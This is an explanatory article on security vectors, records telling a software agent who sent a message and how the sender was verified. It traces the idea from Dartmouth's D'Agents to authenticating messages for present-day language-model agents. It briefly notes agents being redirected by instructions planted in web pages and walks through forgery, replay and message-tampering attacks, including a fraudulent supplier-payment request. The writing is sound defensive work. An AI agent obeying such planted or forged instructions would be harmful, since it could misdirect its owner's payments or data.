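# Security vectors: telling a software agent who sent a message and how the sender was authenticated

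## What a security vector is

A software agent is a program that acts with some independence for a person or organisation, called its owner. It might look things up, buy things or negotiate without someone approving each step. Agents often work by sending messages to other agents, and an agent that receives a message has to decide whether to do what the sender wants. Suppose an agent receives the message "I am Alice's agent. Send me the sales records." Alice may well have a right to the records, but the recipient can't tell from those words whether her agent sent them, because any program that can send a message could send the same words.

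A security vector is a small record that a software agent receives with a message. It names the sending agent's owner and the machine the message came from, and records whether anyone other than the sender has confirmed each name. It also includes a couple of facts about how the message travelled. The term comes from D'Agents, a system that researchers at Dartmouth College built in the 1990s.

### The system it came from

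D'Agents ran mobile agents, which are programs that stop partway through their work on one machine, move across the network with their code and data, and resume on another machine where they left off. Programmers could write them in Tcl (a scripting language), Java or Scheme. The main attraction was that mobile agents could use the network less. If a program has to search a large collection of documents and the connection is poor, it can move to the machine that holds the collection, search there and return with only the few relevant documents.

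The system was originally called Agent Tcl. According to *D'Agents* (Gray, Cybenko and colleagues, 2001), it was first used internally in 1994, released publicly in 1995, and then downloaded several thousand times. The project ended in about 2003, according to Dartmouth College's *D'Agents project* web page, and nobody maintains the software now.

Each participating machine had a server, a program that runs continuously. The server kept track of the agents on its machine, checked who owned each new arrival, and passed those it accepted to an interpreter, the program that executes code in a given language. It also held incoming messages until the recipient collected them. Robert Gray, then a doctoral student at Dartmouth, described these tasks in *Agent Tcl* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1997). Some agents moved between machines, while others stayed on one and offered a service there, such as searching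 a database.

Gray (1996), in *Agent Tcl*, defines an ordinary message between agents as a sequence of bytes with no preset syntax or meaning. So a message had no field for the sender's name, and the sender itself would have filled in any such field.

The system itself controlled access to files, the screen and processor time, and it could already identify the agent making each request, so security vectors hardly mattered for these resources. But in the Dartmouth design, the agent in charge of a database decided who could use it, and it needed to have the sender's identity to decide sensibly. The server checked that identity anyway, so it passed on what it had found.

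### The six facts

Gray, Kotz and colleagues (1998), in *D’Agents*, a chapter in a book on mobile-agent security, list six things that the vector specifies:

- the owner of the sending agent
- whether the server could authenticate that owner, that is, confirm the owner's identity
- the machine that sent the message
- whether the server could authenticate that machine
- whether the message travelled in encrypted form
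- whether the sending agent is on the same machine as the recipient

The two names are of little use without the marks that go with them. In the 1996 paper, Gray wrote of the "apparent identity" of the owner and of the sending server. "Apparent" is the right word because a vector can contain Alice's name next to a mark showing that nobody managed to confirm it. A recipient that reads the name and ignores the mark is no better off than if it had believed the message.

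Whether the sender is on the same machine is the easiest of the six facts to establish. The server communicates with each local agent over a separate channel, so it can tell which one sent a request without cryptography. For a message that arrives over the network, the server needs cryptographic evidence to identify the sender as reliably.

The list changed between the early papers and the 1998 chapter. In 1996 Gray described a record of five items, and the 1997 magazine article has the same five.

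| Item in the record | Agent Tcl, 1996–97 | D'Agents, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the sending agent | yes | yes |
| Owner authenticated? | yes | yes |
| Sending machine | yes | yes |
| Sending machine authenticated? | yes | yes |
| Numerical level of trust in the sending machine | yes | no |
| Message encrypted? | no | yes |
| Sender on the same machine? | no | yes |

The number expressed how much the recipient's server trusted another server, whereas the other items report the results of checks. It is hard to see how a database agent should have treated a 6 differently from a 7. The 1998 design makes that judgement part of the yes-or-no mark on the owner. If the sending machine vouches for the owner, the recipient's server either accepts this or does not. This makes the vector simpler to use, but the recipient can no longer see how much a "yes" depends on another machine's assurance.

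It is not fully clear how the six facts were arranged in the vector, because Gray and colleagues refer to "the same five-element security vector" shortly after listing them. Their sample program shows only part of the layout. It reads the owner's name and status as a pair from position 0 (Tcl counts from zero) and the same-machine mark from position 3.

Two arrangements fit those positions. If the machine's name and status also form a pair, the owner is at 0, the machine at 1, the encryption mark at 2 and the same-machine mark at 3. This follows the order of the list but makes only four elements. If only the owner's details form a pair, there are five elements, but the encryption mark has to come after the same-machine mark, against the order of the list. The number five may be left over from the five-item record of 1996, though that is a guess.

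The layout of the vector remains unsettled, and the documentation is little help. The download page for Dartmouth College's *D'Agents 2.1*, the last release, lists the full documentation as "Not yet written" and offers the manual for version 1.1 instead. Gray described version 1.1 as having limited security, so its manual may not cover the later vector at all. The released source code would show the layout, and Gray's doctoral thesis, *Agent Tcl* (1997), may also, since it describes the system's security mechanisms. The order of the elements matters only to someone who wants to run the old code.

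### What keys, signatures and encryption show

Authentication means establishing who made a request, and authorization means deciding whether that source may have what it asks for. According to *Security for Mobile Agents*, an analysis of the threats that travelling programs bring, authorization can work only from what authentication provides, but authentication does not depend on authorization.

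A security vector carries the results of authentication and contains no permissions. The recipient can be certain it is dealing with Alice's agent and still refuse the request. To decide, it would typically consult an access list, which is kept with a resource and specifies who may do what to it. For example, the access list for sales records might allow Alice to read them, Bob to read and change them, and nobody else to do either.

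The vocabulary of D'Agents blurs this distinction slightly. Its servers treat an agent as "anonymous" if they cannot authenticate its owner, or if they authenticate the owner but do not find that person on the list of authorized users.

D'Agents authenticated owners and machines with public-key cryptography. Each owner and each machine had a pair of keys, which are very large, mathematically linked numbers. The holder kept the private key secret and could give the public key to anyone, because working out the private key from the public one is not feasible. In RSA, the method D'Agents used, data encrypted with one key can be decrypted only with the other.

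To sign a message, the signer's software first computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if even one character of the message does. It then encrypts the hash with the signer's private key and attaches the result, the signature, to the message. The recipient's server decrypts the signature with the signer's public key, computes the hash of the message it received, and compares the two hashes. If they match, somebody who holds the private key signed the message, and nobody has altered it since.

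(One sentence in the 1998 chapter has the owner's *public* key doing the signing. It must be a slip. The rest of the chapter has the private key, and a signature that anyone could produce with a public key would be worthless.)

A matching signature ties a message to a key, but something else has to tie the key to Alice. D'Agents couldn't automatically distribute public keys, so each server had to know in advance the keys of all the users it would recognise, and an agent signed with an unknown key became anonymous. A thief who copies Alice's private key can also produce signatures that match her public key.

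A signature also doesn't show that a message is new. An attacker could record a signed message crossing the network and resend it later, and the signature would still match. Gray and colleagues list this as a weakness of their system and suggest that servers number the messages they exchange.

Encryption is a separate job, which D'Agents left to Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for securing electronic mail. PGP encrypts the message with a new, randomly chosen secret key, encrypts that key with the recipient's public key, and sends both. Only the holder of the matching private key can recover the secret key and read the message.

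Encryption does not tell the recipient who sent a message. Suppose Mallory wants the sales records, which are stored on a machine whose public key is available to anyone. Mallory writes "I am Alice's agent", encrypts the message with that key using PGP, and sends it. The machine decrypts the message, and the vector correctly records "yes" for encryption, even though Mallory's claim is false. Only requiring a signature would have exposed Mallory, who cannot sign with Alice's key.

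Keys that two parties share are an exception. If only Alice's agent and a server hold a secret key, a message that makes sense when the server decrypts it with that key very probably came from Alice's agent. Agent Tcl used such session keys in 1996 to stop other programs from posing as an agent that had already registered with a server. By 1998 its developers had switched to signing each request from a remote agent, because PGP gave no direct access to its secret-key routines. They planned to return to session keys, which are much faster, once they had replaced PGP.

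### Who writes the vector

The verifier has to write the security vector, because if the sender wrote it, "owner: Alice, authenticated: yes" would be as unverified as the message "I am Alice's agent". A verifier is the component that checks signatures and connections. In D'Agents, it is the server on the recipient's machine. Gray wrote in 1996 that, for each message from another agent, "the local server attaches" the record.

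The receiving program also keeps the message text and the security vector separate. In the sample code from 1998, the command that collects a message puts the text in one variable and the vector in another. If Mallory types a convincing imitation of a vector into the body of a message, it goes into the text variable, which the code that checks the owner doesn't read.

In a sense, the recipient has no choice but to trust its own server. Gray and colleagues concede that, without special hardware, nothing can stop a machine from doing anything to an agent that is running on it. A dishonest server could rewrite the database agent's code or copy the database, so relying on the server for the vector too adds very little risk.

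The sender keeps some influence because it decides whether to sign and encrypt its messages. In 1998, D'Agents had both switched off by default because PGP was slow, so many honest agents probably sent messages that gave the server nothing to check. A "no" beside the owner's name means that the server lacks adequate proof of the owner's identity. It is not evidence of fraud, and some services in D'Agents could reasonably ignore it. For a public search engine, for instance, it matters little whose agent sends a query.

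When an agent leaves its home machine, its owner's private key stays behind, so the machine it is visiting signs its messages and reports whether it could authenticate the owner. The recipient's server still writes the vector, but it relies on that report for the owner's identity. The agent cannot influence the report unless it has corrupted the machine it is visiting.

### The same question for a language-model agent

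Agents built on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write it, have the same problem that D'Agents had. Suppose a small firm uses such an agent to handle its invoices, and the agent can read incoming mail and make payments. It receives a message from a sender claiming to be the managing director's assistant. The sender writes that a supplier has changed banks and that today's payment should go to the new account.

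Before paying, the agent would need to know much the same things as the database agent at Dartmouth: whether the sender belongs to the director, which system the message came from, and whether anyone has verified each of these. It would also need to know whether the sender is running inside the firm's systems or on the internet. An encrypted connection would not help much, since a fraudster can have one too.

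The firm's mail software may have checked some of this when the message came in. But if the software passes only the text to the model, the agent has just a new account number and the sender's claim about who they are.

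## Choosing which facts the recipient needs

A fact belongs in a security vector if knowing it would change some recipient's decision. Including it also has drawbacks, because somebody has to establish it, a programmer has to interpret it correctly, and it may expose the person behind the agent. Some of the six facts in D'Agents meet this test better than others, and a few that its designers left out now look more useful than some they included.

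### The original six

The owner's name is the most useful fact, because access lists are usually lists of owners. D'Agents servers also used it for their own decisions. According to Gray and colleagues, one agent could terminate another only if both had the same owner or if the first agent's owner was the system administrator. Knowing the owner's name doesn't establish that the owner wants what the message requests. Alice may have made a mistake in her agent's code, or a machine the agent visited may have altered it. An agent built on a language model can also act against its owner's wishes because of something it read, such as a web page with instructions planted in it. A service that treats all senders the same doesn't need the owner's name.

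If the server gives the owner's name, it must also include the mark that shows whether it authenticated the owner. A "yes" confirms only whose agent it is, and the usual mistake is to take it as a sign that the agent is behaving properly.

The sending machine matters because, as Gray and colleagues point out, a malicious machine can change an agent arbitrarily or lie about its owner. If a recipient learns that an intruder controls a machine, it can refuse everything from there, including messages from agents whose owners it trusts. But the recipient shouldn't assume that whoever runs the machine is responsible for the message. In D'Agents the machine was often just a host, and hosting companies have since made its name even less informative. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, looked up every remotely reachable server in the public registry for the Model Context Protocol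 (MCP), which connects agents to tools. Of 1,424 addresses, 42% were behind Cloudflare, and 75% were behind Cloudflare, Amazon or Google. Agents contact these servers rather than send requests from them, but if senders use the same hosts, the machine's name will often identify only a cloud company with many customers. The name of the service that runs the agent would be more useful.

Whether the server authenticated the machine matters most when an agent is away from home, because the owner's identity then depends on that machine's report. An authenticated machine may still be compromised, since an intruder who controls it can use its key. Attestation, which is evidence of what software a machine is running, addresses part of this problem. The authentication mark is unnecessary when the sender and recipient share a machine.

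Encryption affects whether others could have read the message. An agent that receives a password over an unencrypted connection should assume that somebody else has it too, and ask for a new one. As Mallory's message showed, encryption is no evidence of who wrote the text. An encryption mark of "yes" may also not cover the whole journey, because a hosting company in front of a server may decrypt traffic at its own edge before passing it on, and so could have read the message. Where every connection is encrypted, the mark is always "yes" and can't change any decision, so it can be left out.

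D'Agents relied heavily on the last fact, whether the sender is on the same machine. Its components for guarding files, the screen and other built-in resources gave remote agents no access, and in a typical configuration only local agents could register with a server. But a local agent was not necessarily trustworthy, because agents were mobile and a stranger's agent could travel to the machine. Today unrelated customers' agents may share a cloud machine, where knowing that a sender is local is nearly useless. It would be more useful to tell the invoice agent whether the sender is inside its firm's trust domain, meaning the set of machines that accept one another's statements about who a sender is.

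### Why yes or no is too coarse

In D'Agents, a "no" beside the owner's name could arise in at least five ways:

- The sender had switched signatures off.
- The server did not know the key behind the signature.
- The signature did not match the message.
- The sending machine vouched for the owner, but the server did not trust that machine.
- The sending machine reported that it could not authenticate the owner either.

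Only the mismatched signature points to tampering or forgery. The other cases are ordinary, and the recipient can't tell an honest colleague's unsigned message from a failed forgery.

Three results would separate these cases. An identity is *verified* if a check succeeded, *claimed but unchecked* if the sender supplied a name that the verifier did not or could not test, and *checked and failed* if the evidence contradicted the claim. A signature from an unknown key is unchecked, because the verifier has nothing to compare it with. A signature from a key its owner has reported stolen is a failure, even if it is mathematically valid.

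An unchecked sender and one who failed the check should both get the access a complete stranger would get. If unchecked senders got more, a forger who expected to fail could leave the signature off to gain that access. The recipient can ask an unchecked sender to sign the message and send it again, but a failure is a reason to alert somebody, because a key may be out of date or someone may be posing as Alice.

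"Verified" also needs more detail. In D'Agents, a "yes" could mean either the owner's signature or another machine's assurance, and authentication methods now vary more widely. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that API keys and bearer tokens do not prove identity. Both are strings that a program presents to gain access to a service, and anyone with a copy can use them. People often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST (2026) finalized separate guidelines on protecting tokens that September.

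A stronger method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a cryptographic key. The sender has to prove with each request that it holds the key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. A recipient might reasonably accept a bearer token from an agent that wants to read a calendar but require proof of possession from one that wants to make a payment. To apply that rule, the recipient needs to know which method the verifier used.

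The recipient needs the time of the authentication check because it may act on the message much later. A message may wait to be collected, and a language-model agent can work for hours on one task. In the meantime, the owner of a stolen key may have cancelled it. A recipient that has the time of the check can request a new one before it does something irreversible.

The verifier's name was unnecessary in D'Agents because the recipient's own server always wrote the vector. In a modern firm, a mail gateway might check the sender, another program might deliver the message, and the agent might run somewhere else. If the gateway is found to have accepted forged mail all week, somebody has to find the messages it approved, and the verifier's name in each vector identifies them.

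Status, method, time and verifier record things that happened, and a programmer can write a rule for each, so they avoid the problem with the numerical level of trust that D'Agents dropped. A recipient that needs only a yes or no can derive it from these details, which couldn't be recovered if the yes or no were all it received.

### What it means to identify an agent

D'Agents identified an owner and a machine. Standards bodies are now arguing over which of at least four things to identify: the software, the particular running copy of it, the organisation that operates it, and the person it acts for.

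NIST began its work on agent identity and authorization in February with a concept paper for public comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In that August post, NIST takes the position that an agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October, and NIST had announced it as a discussion of design principles.

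NIST's most relevant concern here is that people share their own passwords with agents or run agents under their own accounts. If Alice does this, a service can't tell her from her agent. A security vector based on that login would correctly list Alice as the verified owner but would still mislead the recipient, because she may never have seen the message.

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the distinction between a program and a running copy of it came up at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The session was about OAuth, the standard that lets a program use someone's account without their password. OAuth gives each client program an identifier, but people have not always been precise about whether it stands for the program or for one running copy. The question becomes pressing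 when an agent creates a subagent to do part of a task, because both may run the same software under the same identifier, with quite different instructions.

Flanagan also asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and the facts needed depend on the reason. Settling who is liable after a bad purchase requires knowing who was involved and what authority each had. A website operator who wants to serve agents more efficiently may need to know only that the visitor is an agent. Some businesses also want to spot agents because an agent that compares prices never sees their advertisements.

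Others want to link each agent firmly to a person. SpruceID, a digital-identity company with an interest in the outcome, proposes giving each agent a lasting identifier, tied to the organisation that owns the agent and traceable to a responsible legal person, with separate, short-lived permissions. Andy Kotz summarises comments to NIST from two industry coalitions that also want auditable records distinguishing what a human intended from what an agent did. Flanagan replies, in effect, that a service can establish that an agent is authorised to do something without learning who authorised it.

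These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different moments. When a request arrives, the recipient has to decide whether the sender has the authority it claims. If something goes wrong later, somebody has to find a person to hold responsible. The operator could keep its own record of the link between the agent and that person and disclose it in a dispute, so the vector would need to identify only the operator and the running agent. But if the access list names Alice, the recipient needs her name when the request arrives.

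That arrangement depends on the operator being honest, which a fraudster's operator will not be. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that NIST's project does not aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may cover them. The false message about a supplier's bank account would come from such a source.

### Additions for present-day agents

An identifier for the running agent is the easiest addition to justify. If Alice has ten agents at work and one starts making strange requests, the recipient can block it and keep serving the other nine. D'Agents already had the data needed for such an identifier. Gray and colleagues suggested that tokens giving an agent access to a resource include the agent's local number and the time it arrived on the machine. No other agent would ever have that combination, and an agent that left and returned would get a new arrival time, making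 its old token useless. A modern equivalent would be a random identifier, new for each task, that the operator can match to its own logs.

The program's name and the version of its language model are much harder to justify including. As Flanagan observes, knowing which software is making a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. A recipient might want to refuse a version with a known flaw, but it generally has only the sender's word for the version, and an attacker would claim a sound one. Investigators may want the version afterwards, but the operator can log it under the run's identifier, so most vectors can leave it out.

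The task and limits set by an agent's owner can change the recipient's decision even when the sender's identity is certain. Suppose the managing director really does have an assistant agent and has told it to book travel and spend no more than £500. The recipient should refuse a request from that agent to redirect a supplier's payment. NIST recommends giving agents narrow permissions because they carry out broad instructions in unpredictable ways. It mentions an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can express finer limits than older tokens.

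A limit of this kind can only narrow what the agent may ask for. The recipient still consults its own access list to decide what to permit. If the limit is missing, the recipient should assume that the agent has no authority to spend or change anything, since otherwise an attacker could gain authority by deleting the limit. The recipient doesn't need the full description of the task. For example, the invoice agent has to know that payments are off limits, but not where the director is going.

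The vector should include the intended recipient because a signature stays valid when someone forwards the message. Suppose Alice's agent signs "Please delete my account", encrypts it for a bookshop and sends it. The bookshop can decrypt the message, encrypt it again for Alice's bank and send it on with her signature intact. Naming the bookshop in the signed text prevents this, because the bank can then tell that the message wasn't meant for it. NIST recommends the same precaution for tokens, so that each works only at the service it is meant for.

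An expiry time limits the damage from old messages, including ones an attacker has recorded. Somebody can still send a copy before the message expires, so the message numbers the Dartmouth group suggested are still necessary. The verifier could check both the expiry time and the intended recipient, and discard any message that fails either check. But the recipient should still get the expiry time itself, because a message that was current on delivery may be stale by the time a slow agent acts on it.

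### The case for sending less

Each of these additions helps a recipient, but some also help anyone who wants to study the people behind the agents. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Those instructions reveal far more than a record of visits to airline websites would, and nobody involved in the booking needs all of them. The greater worry is that stable identifiers would let separate services match their records and combine all this information.

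Whoever carries a message has to know where to deliver it, so an observer on the network can see the addresses at both ends and the time, length and direction of each message, even if encryption hides every word. Dangol calls the resulting record of who contacts whom the communication graph, and tested how much it reveals about agents' work.

The test used official sample agents for A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, with real calls to models from OpenAI and Google. Dangol arranged the agents into nine kinds of task, each in three variants, and trained a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) on the traffic alone. It identified the kind of task 67% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 37% after 30% of a task and had reached 67% by the 40% point.

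An observer who recognises a workflow early can act on it first. For example, a lookup for a sanctions-screening agent, followed by calls to agents for payment and contract review, suggests that someone is arranging a cross-border deal. In a live test, an adversary with only this kind of metadata recognised workflows from their first steps and took a competing action first in nearly every contested round.

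Dangol reports that the classifier's advantage vanished on task structures absent from its training data, and that traffic between the components of ordinary online services was at least as easy to read. But the company that runs those components can already see everything inside them, whereas agents from different organisations communicate across networks that neither side controls, so third parties can watch them. Because servers are concentrated behind a few cloud companies, those companies are well placed to watch this traffic.

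Changing identifiers is a weak defence by itself. In the test, it left the classifier's accuracy at six times chance, partly because the agents were all behind one coordinating program, so their addresses revealed little to begin with. Padding messages to standard sizes and sending them at regular intervals reduced accuracy to 4.2 times chance. Accuracy fell to chance only when padding and regular timing were combined with changing identifiers.

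A shorter security vector would therefore do little against an observer on the network, who can't read the vector anyway if the recipient's own server writes it. The length matters when recipients keep logs. A recipient that stores every vector has a record of its own part of the communication graph, with names attached, and several recipients could combine their logs.

Dangol would replace lasting identities with tokens that prove what an agent is entitled to, without letting services link one use to another. This seems ideal for a paid search service. It suits the sales records less well, because the firm could confirm that each reader was entitled to see them but not find out who had leaked them. A sensible compromise is to let the owner field contain an organisation's name or a pseudonym wherever the recipient's rules do not depend on a particular person.

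### An example vector

Suppose the invoice agent receives the request to pay a supplier's new account. This time the sender really is the managing director's assistant agent, but a fraudulent email has misled the assistant. The firm's message server checks the request and delivers the following vector.

| Field | Value in the example | Required or optional | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Managing director | Required | Access lists usually refer to owners; an organisation or pseudonym may do |
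| Status of the owner's identity | Verified | Required | Without it, the name is only a claim |
| Method, time and verifier | Signature with the assistant's registered key; 09:14; firm's message server | Required | A check that suffices for reading a calendar may not suffice for a payment |
| Sending system | Firm's assistant service; verified | Required | The recipient can refuse everything from a compromised system |
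| Inside the firm's trust domain? | Yes | Optional | The recipient can often work it out from the sending system |
| Run identifier | 7f3a91, new for each task | Required | The recipient can block one run without blocking the owner's others |
| Intended recipient | Invoice agent | Required | Nobody can reuse the message elsewhere |
| Expiry | 09:30 | Required | The recipient may act long after delivery |
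| Limits set by the owner | Travel bookings up to £500; verified | Optional | Public services don't need them; if absent, the agent may not spend or change anything |
| Encrypted in transit? | Yes, as far as the message server | Optional | It matters only if the message contains a secret and some connections are unencrypted |
| Program and model version | Left out | Optional | It seldom changes a decision, and the operator can log it |

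Every check on the sender has succeeded, but the invoice agent should still refuse, because changing a supplier's bank details is not a travel booking. If the fraudster had written to the invoice agent directly, the owner's status would have been "claimed but unchecked" and the sending system a mail server outside the firm.

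## Establishing who sent a message

The message server in the example needed evidence before it marked the managing director's identity as "verified". If the sender is on the same machine, the operating system can supply that evidence. If the message comes over a network, the evidence has to be cryptographic, because somebody along the way could have written or changed the message.

### On one machine

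D'Agents gave each local agent its own channel to the server, so Gray and colleagues saw no need for cryptography between agents on one machine. The server had already checked the agent's signature and recorded its owner when the agent registered or arrived from another machine. To fill in the vector for a message, the server only had to look up the recorded owner of the agent on that channel. If it had accepted the agent as anonymous, the agent's local messages were anonymous too.

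Programs on Linux and similar systems can get much the same information from the kernel, the core of the operating system. They connect through a Unix domain socket, which works like a network connection but stays inside one machine. According to Linux man-pages' *UNIX(7)*, the receiving program can get the other program's process number, which identifies one running program, and the numbers of the user account and group it runs under from the kernel. A verifier with a list of who uses which account can use the account number to look up the owner's name.

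The sender has little influence over these numbers. According to the Arch Linux manual page for getpeereid, a function that returns the account and group, a program can change what the other side receives only by connecting under a different account. Linux also lets programs attach the numbers to individual messages, and a program with administrator rights can attach numbers that aren't its own. This matters little in practice because an administrator can already do almost anything on the machine.

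The process number is much less dependable than the account, because the system reuses it. Suppose Mallory has an account on the machine and runs a program as process 4312. The program connects to the verifier, sends a request and exits, and the system then gives 4312 to a trusted payroll program. If the verifier looks up process 4312 after that, it will attribute Mallory's request to payroll. Linux 6.5 fixed this with an option to give the verifier a handle that can only refer to the original process. Luca Boccassi added support for the option to D-Bus, the message system that Linux desktop programs use.

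A program can also pass an open socket to a different program. The kernel reports the numbers recorded at the moment of connection, so the second program sends its messages under the identity of the first. Documentation on docs.rs, a site for Rust libraries, calls the process number "almost impossible to use correctly", both for this reason and because numbers are reused. Some systems, including macOS, don't report the process number through this mechanism.

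The account number is more reliable but often too general. If Alice runs ten agents under her own account, the kernel reports the same account for all ten, so the verifier can fill in the owner but not the run identifier. One fix is to give each agent its own account. Another is to give each agent its own socket, placed where only that agent can reach it, which is roughly what D'Agents did.

### A signed message in D'Agents

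Now suppose that Alice's agent is on her home machine and wants to query a database agent on another machine. The message goes through these steps:

1. The agent switches on signatures, and also encryption if the message is confidential.
2. It gives D'Agents the message and the recipient's address.
3. D'Agents saves the message in a file and starts PGP as a separate program.
4. PGP signs the message with Alice's private key, using a hash algorithm called MD5.
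5. If encryption is on, PGP also encrypts the message for the destination machine, using a cipher called IDEA.
6. D'Agents sends the result to the server on the destination machine.
7. That server decrypts the message if necessary, checks the signature with its copy of Alice's public key, and delivers the message with a security vector.

The vector lists Alice as the authenticated owner and records that the sender is on another machine and whether the message was encrypted. It is less clear what the server could record for the sending machine. Only Alice's key has signed the message, and her signature doesn't show which machine she used. Gray and colleagues don't explain how the server authenticated the machine in this case. Perhaps it didn't, and for most recipients the owner's signature would have been enough.

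The general method is still sound, but MD5 is no longer secure enough for it. Researchers have since found ways to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a signature on one would also match the other.

### Authenticating the connection

Most network traffic now relies on Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web pages. TLS uses certificates, which are documents that link a name to a public key and are signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks such links. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents its certificate and signs data unique to that connection, which proves that it holds the matching private key. The two sides also agree on secret session keys, which protect everything they send until the connection closes.

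In ordinary TLS, only the server presents a certificate. An agent that receives requests acts as the server, so its connection is encrypted but it can't tell who the sender is. In mutual TLS, the sender also presents a certificate and proves possession of its key in the same way. The verifier can then fill in the sending system, its status, and the encryption mark.

Mutual TLS doesn't usually identify the owner of the agent that sent a message. If a hosting service runs agents for fifty customers and sends all their messages over one connection, the verifier gets the same certificate for every message. The certificate could identify the owner only if each owner, or each agent, had a separate certificate and connection.

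The protection also covers only a single connection. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) notes that the path between two programs may consist of several TLS connections, for example because a gateway decrypts incoming traffic and opens a new connection to the service behind it. The service has then authenticated only the gateway, and needs another way to learn who connected to the gateway, such as a header that the gateway adds.

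### Giving programs names

Mutual TLS does not specify which name belongs in the certificate or how a program gets its certificate. Somebody could copy a private key onto each machine by hand, but would then have to protect and replace all those keys. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for automating this work. Each program, which SPIFFE calls a workload, has a name such as spiffe://example.org/invoice-agent, where example.org is the trust domain. SPIRE is a widely used implementation of SPIFFE.

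A newly started program has no secret with which to prove its identity. The SPIFFE specification therefore forbids the service that issues identities from demanding one, and suggests identifying the caller through the kernel's information about the socket. SPIRE converts this local evidence into a certificate that works across a network. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how:

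1. The program connects over a local socket to a SPIRE component on its machine. (SPIRE calls this component an agent, but it acts for nobody and isn't an agent in the usual sense.)
2. The component gets the caller's process number from the kernel and collects facts about that process, such as its account and the container it runs in.
3. It compares these facts with rules that an administrator has registered.
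4. If a rule matches, it gives the program a short-lived certificate, the private key, and a trust bundle, which contains the public keys of the authorities that sign certificates.

When this program contacts another, the recipient checks the certificate's signature against its own trust bundle, checks the expiry time and compares the name with the ones it expects. The name identifies the sending system, and the verifier can also tell from the first part of the name whether the sender is inside the firm's trust domain.

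The administrator's rules determine how precisely the name identifies an agent. In an example from Unit 42, every program in one area of a cluster that uses a particular service account gets the same name. Ten copies of an invoice agent would share that name, so the verifier could not fill in the run identifier unless the operator arranged a separate name for each run. The scheme also relies on the machine being secure, because an attacker with full control of a machine can obtain every identity issued to programs on it.

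The Internet Engineering Task Force's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group is addressing the same problem. Its draft standards also use names within a trust domain, but focus more on protecting individual messages. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) describes a token, signed by its issuer, that contains the sender's name and public key. The sender includes the token in each request and signs the request with its private key, so someone who copies only the token can't sign new requests. SPIFFE certificates have the same advantage, but SPIFFE also has a token format that programs use as a bearer token.

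### Signing the message

The WIMSE draft builds on RFC 9421, by Backman and colleagues, which sets out a general method for signing messages sent over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most online services use. Signing a whole HTTP message would be impractical because the systems that relay it may legitimately reorder, add or remove headers. So the sender chooses which parts to sign, copies them into a text in a fixed format, and signs that text. The verifier rebuilds the text from the message it received and checks the signature against it.

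One of their examples is a small request to a server at example.com:

| Part of the request | Value | Signed? |
|---|---|---|
| Method | POST | Yes |
| Host | example.com | Yes |
| Path | /foo | Yes |
| Query string | param=Value&Pet=dog | No |
| Date header | 20 April 2021, 02:07:55 | No |
| Content type | JSON | Yes |
| Content length | 18 bytes | Yes |
| Content digest | A hash of the body | Yes |
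| Body | {"hello": "world"} | Only through the digest |

The signature also covers its own creation time and the name of the key.

Suppose Mallory controls a gateway that decrypts this request and passes it on. Mallory can change "dog" to "cat" in the query string, or alter the date, and the signature will still match. The recipient could detect a change to the body, because its hash would no longer match the signed digest.

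If the sender had left out the digest, Mallory could replace the body. The new body would still have to be 18 bytes of JSON to match the signed length and type, but {"hello": "there"} meets both requirements. In a payment request, the new account number would probably have as many digits as the old one, so the length would still match. The same attack works if the sender signs the digest but the verifier never compares it with the body, since the digest header hasn't changed.

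The verifier therefore needs its own list of parts that a sender must sign. Without one, it might accept a signature that covers nothing, which an attacker could attach to any message. Backman and colleagues advise trusting only the signed parts and suggest removing sensitive unsigned parts before anything else processes the message. Salowey and Sheffer require the sender to sign the query string and, if the message has a body, its digest. They leave out the host, which gateways often rewrite, and have the sender sign the name of the intended recipient instead.

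A signature can fill in the owner, the sending system or the run identifier, depending on whose key it is. The verifier has to check that the key belongs to the expected sender, because an attacker could capture a message and add their own valid signature. It must also record why verification failed, because an unknown key and an altered body both produce errors under RFC 9421, but only the altered body counts as a failed check in the vector. The alteration may still be harmless, since a relay that compresses the body changes its digest.

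Signatures also have the advantage of outlasting the connection. When a TLS connection closes, the recipient has only its server's record that the sender was authenticated. An agent that collects the message two days later has to trust that record. If the message is signed, the agent can repeat the check itself.

In *Agent Transfer Protocol*, Qiu, Miao and colleagues (2026) designed a system that lets an agent check a message's signature again after the message has been stored. Like email, it uses a server for each organisation. The sender's server signs the message together with both addresses, and the recipient's server stores it until an agent collects it. The agent's check works as long as the original public key is still available and trusted. In their tests, a separate program verified stored messages.

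The signature in that system belongs to the organisation's domain, so it is evidence that the message came from that domain and that nobody has altered it since. Qiu and colleagues leave it to other mechanisms to identify the individual author and check the author's permissions. Anyone who runs the domain's server could sign a message in the name of any agent at that domain.

### Checking the machine's software

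Remote attestation gives a verifier evidence about a machine's software, which a valid certificate does not. A common version uses a security chip with a private key that never leaves the chip. As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it, and the chip adds these hashes to a record that nobody can reset without restarting the machine. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the record. The verifier then compares the record with the values approved software would produce.

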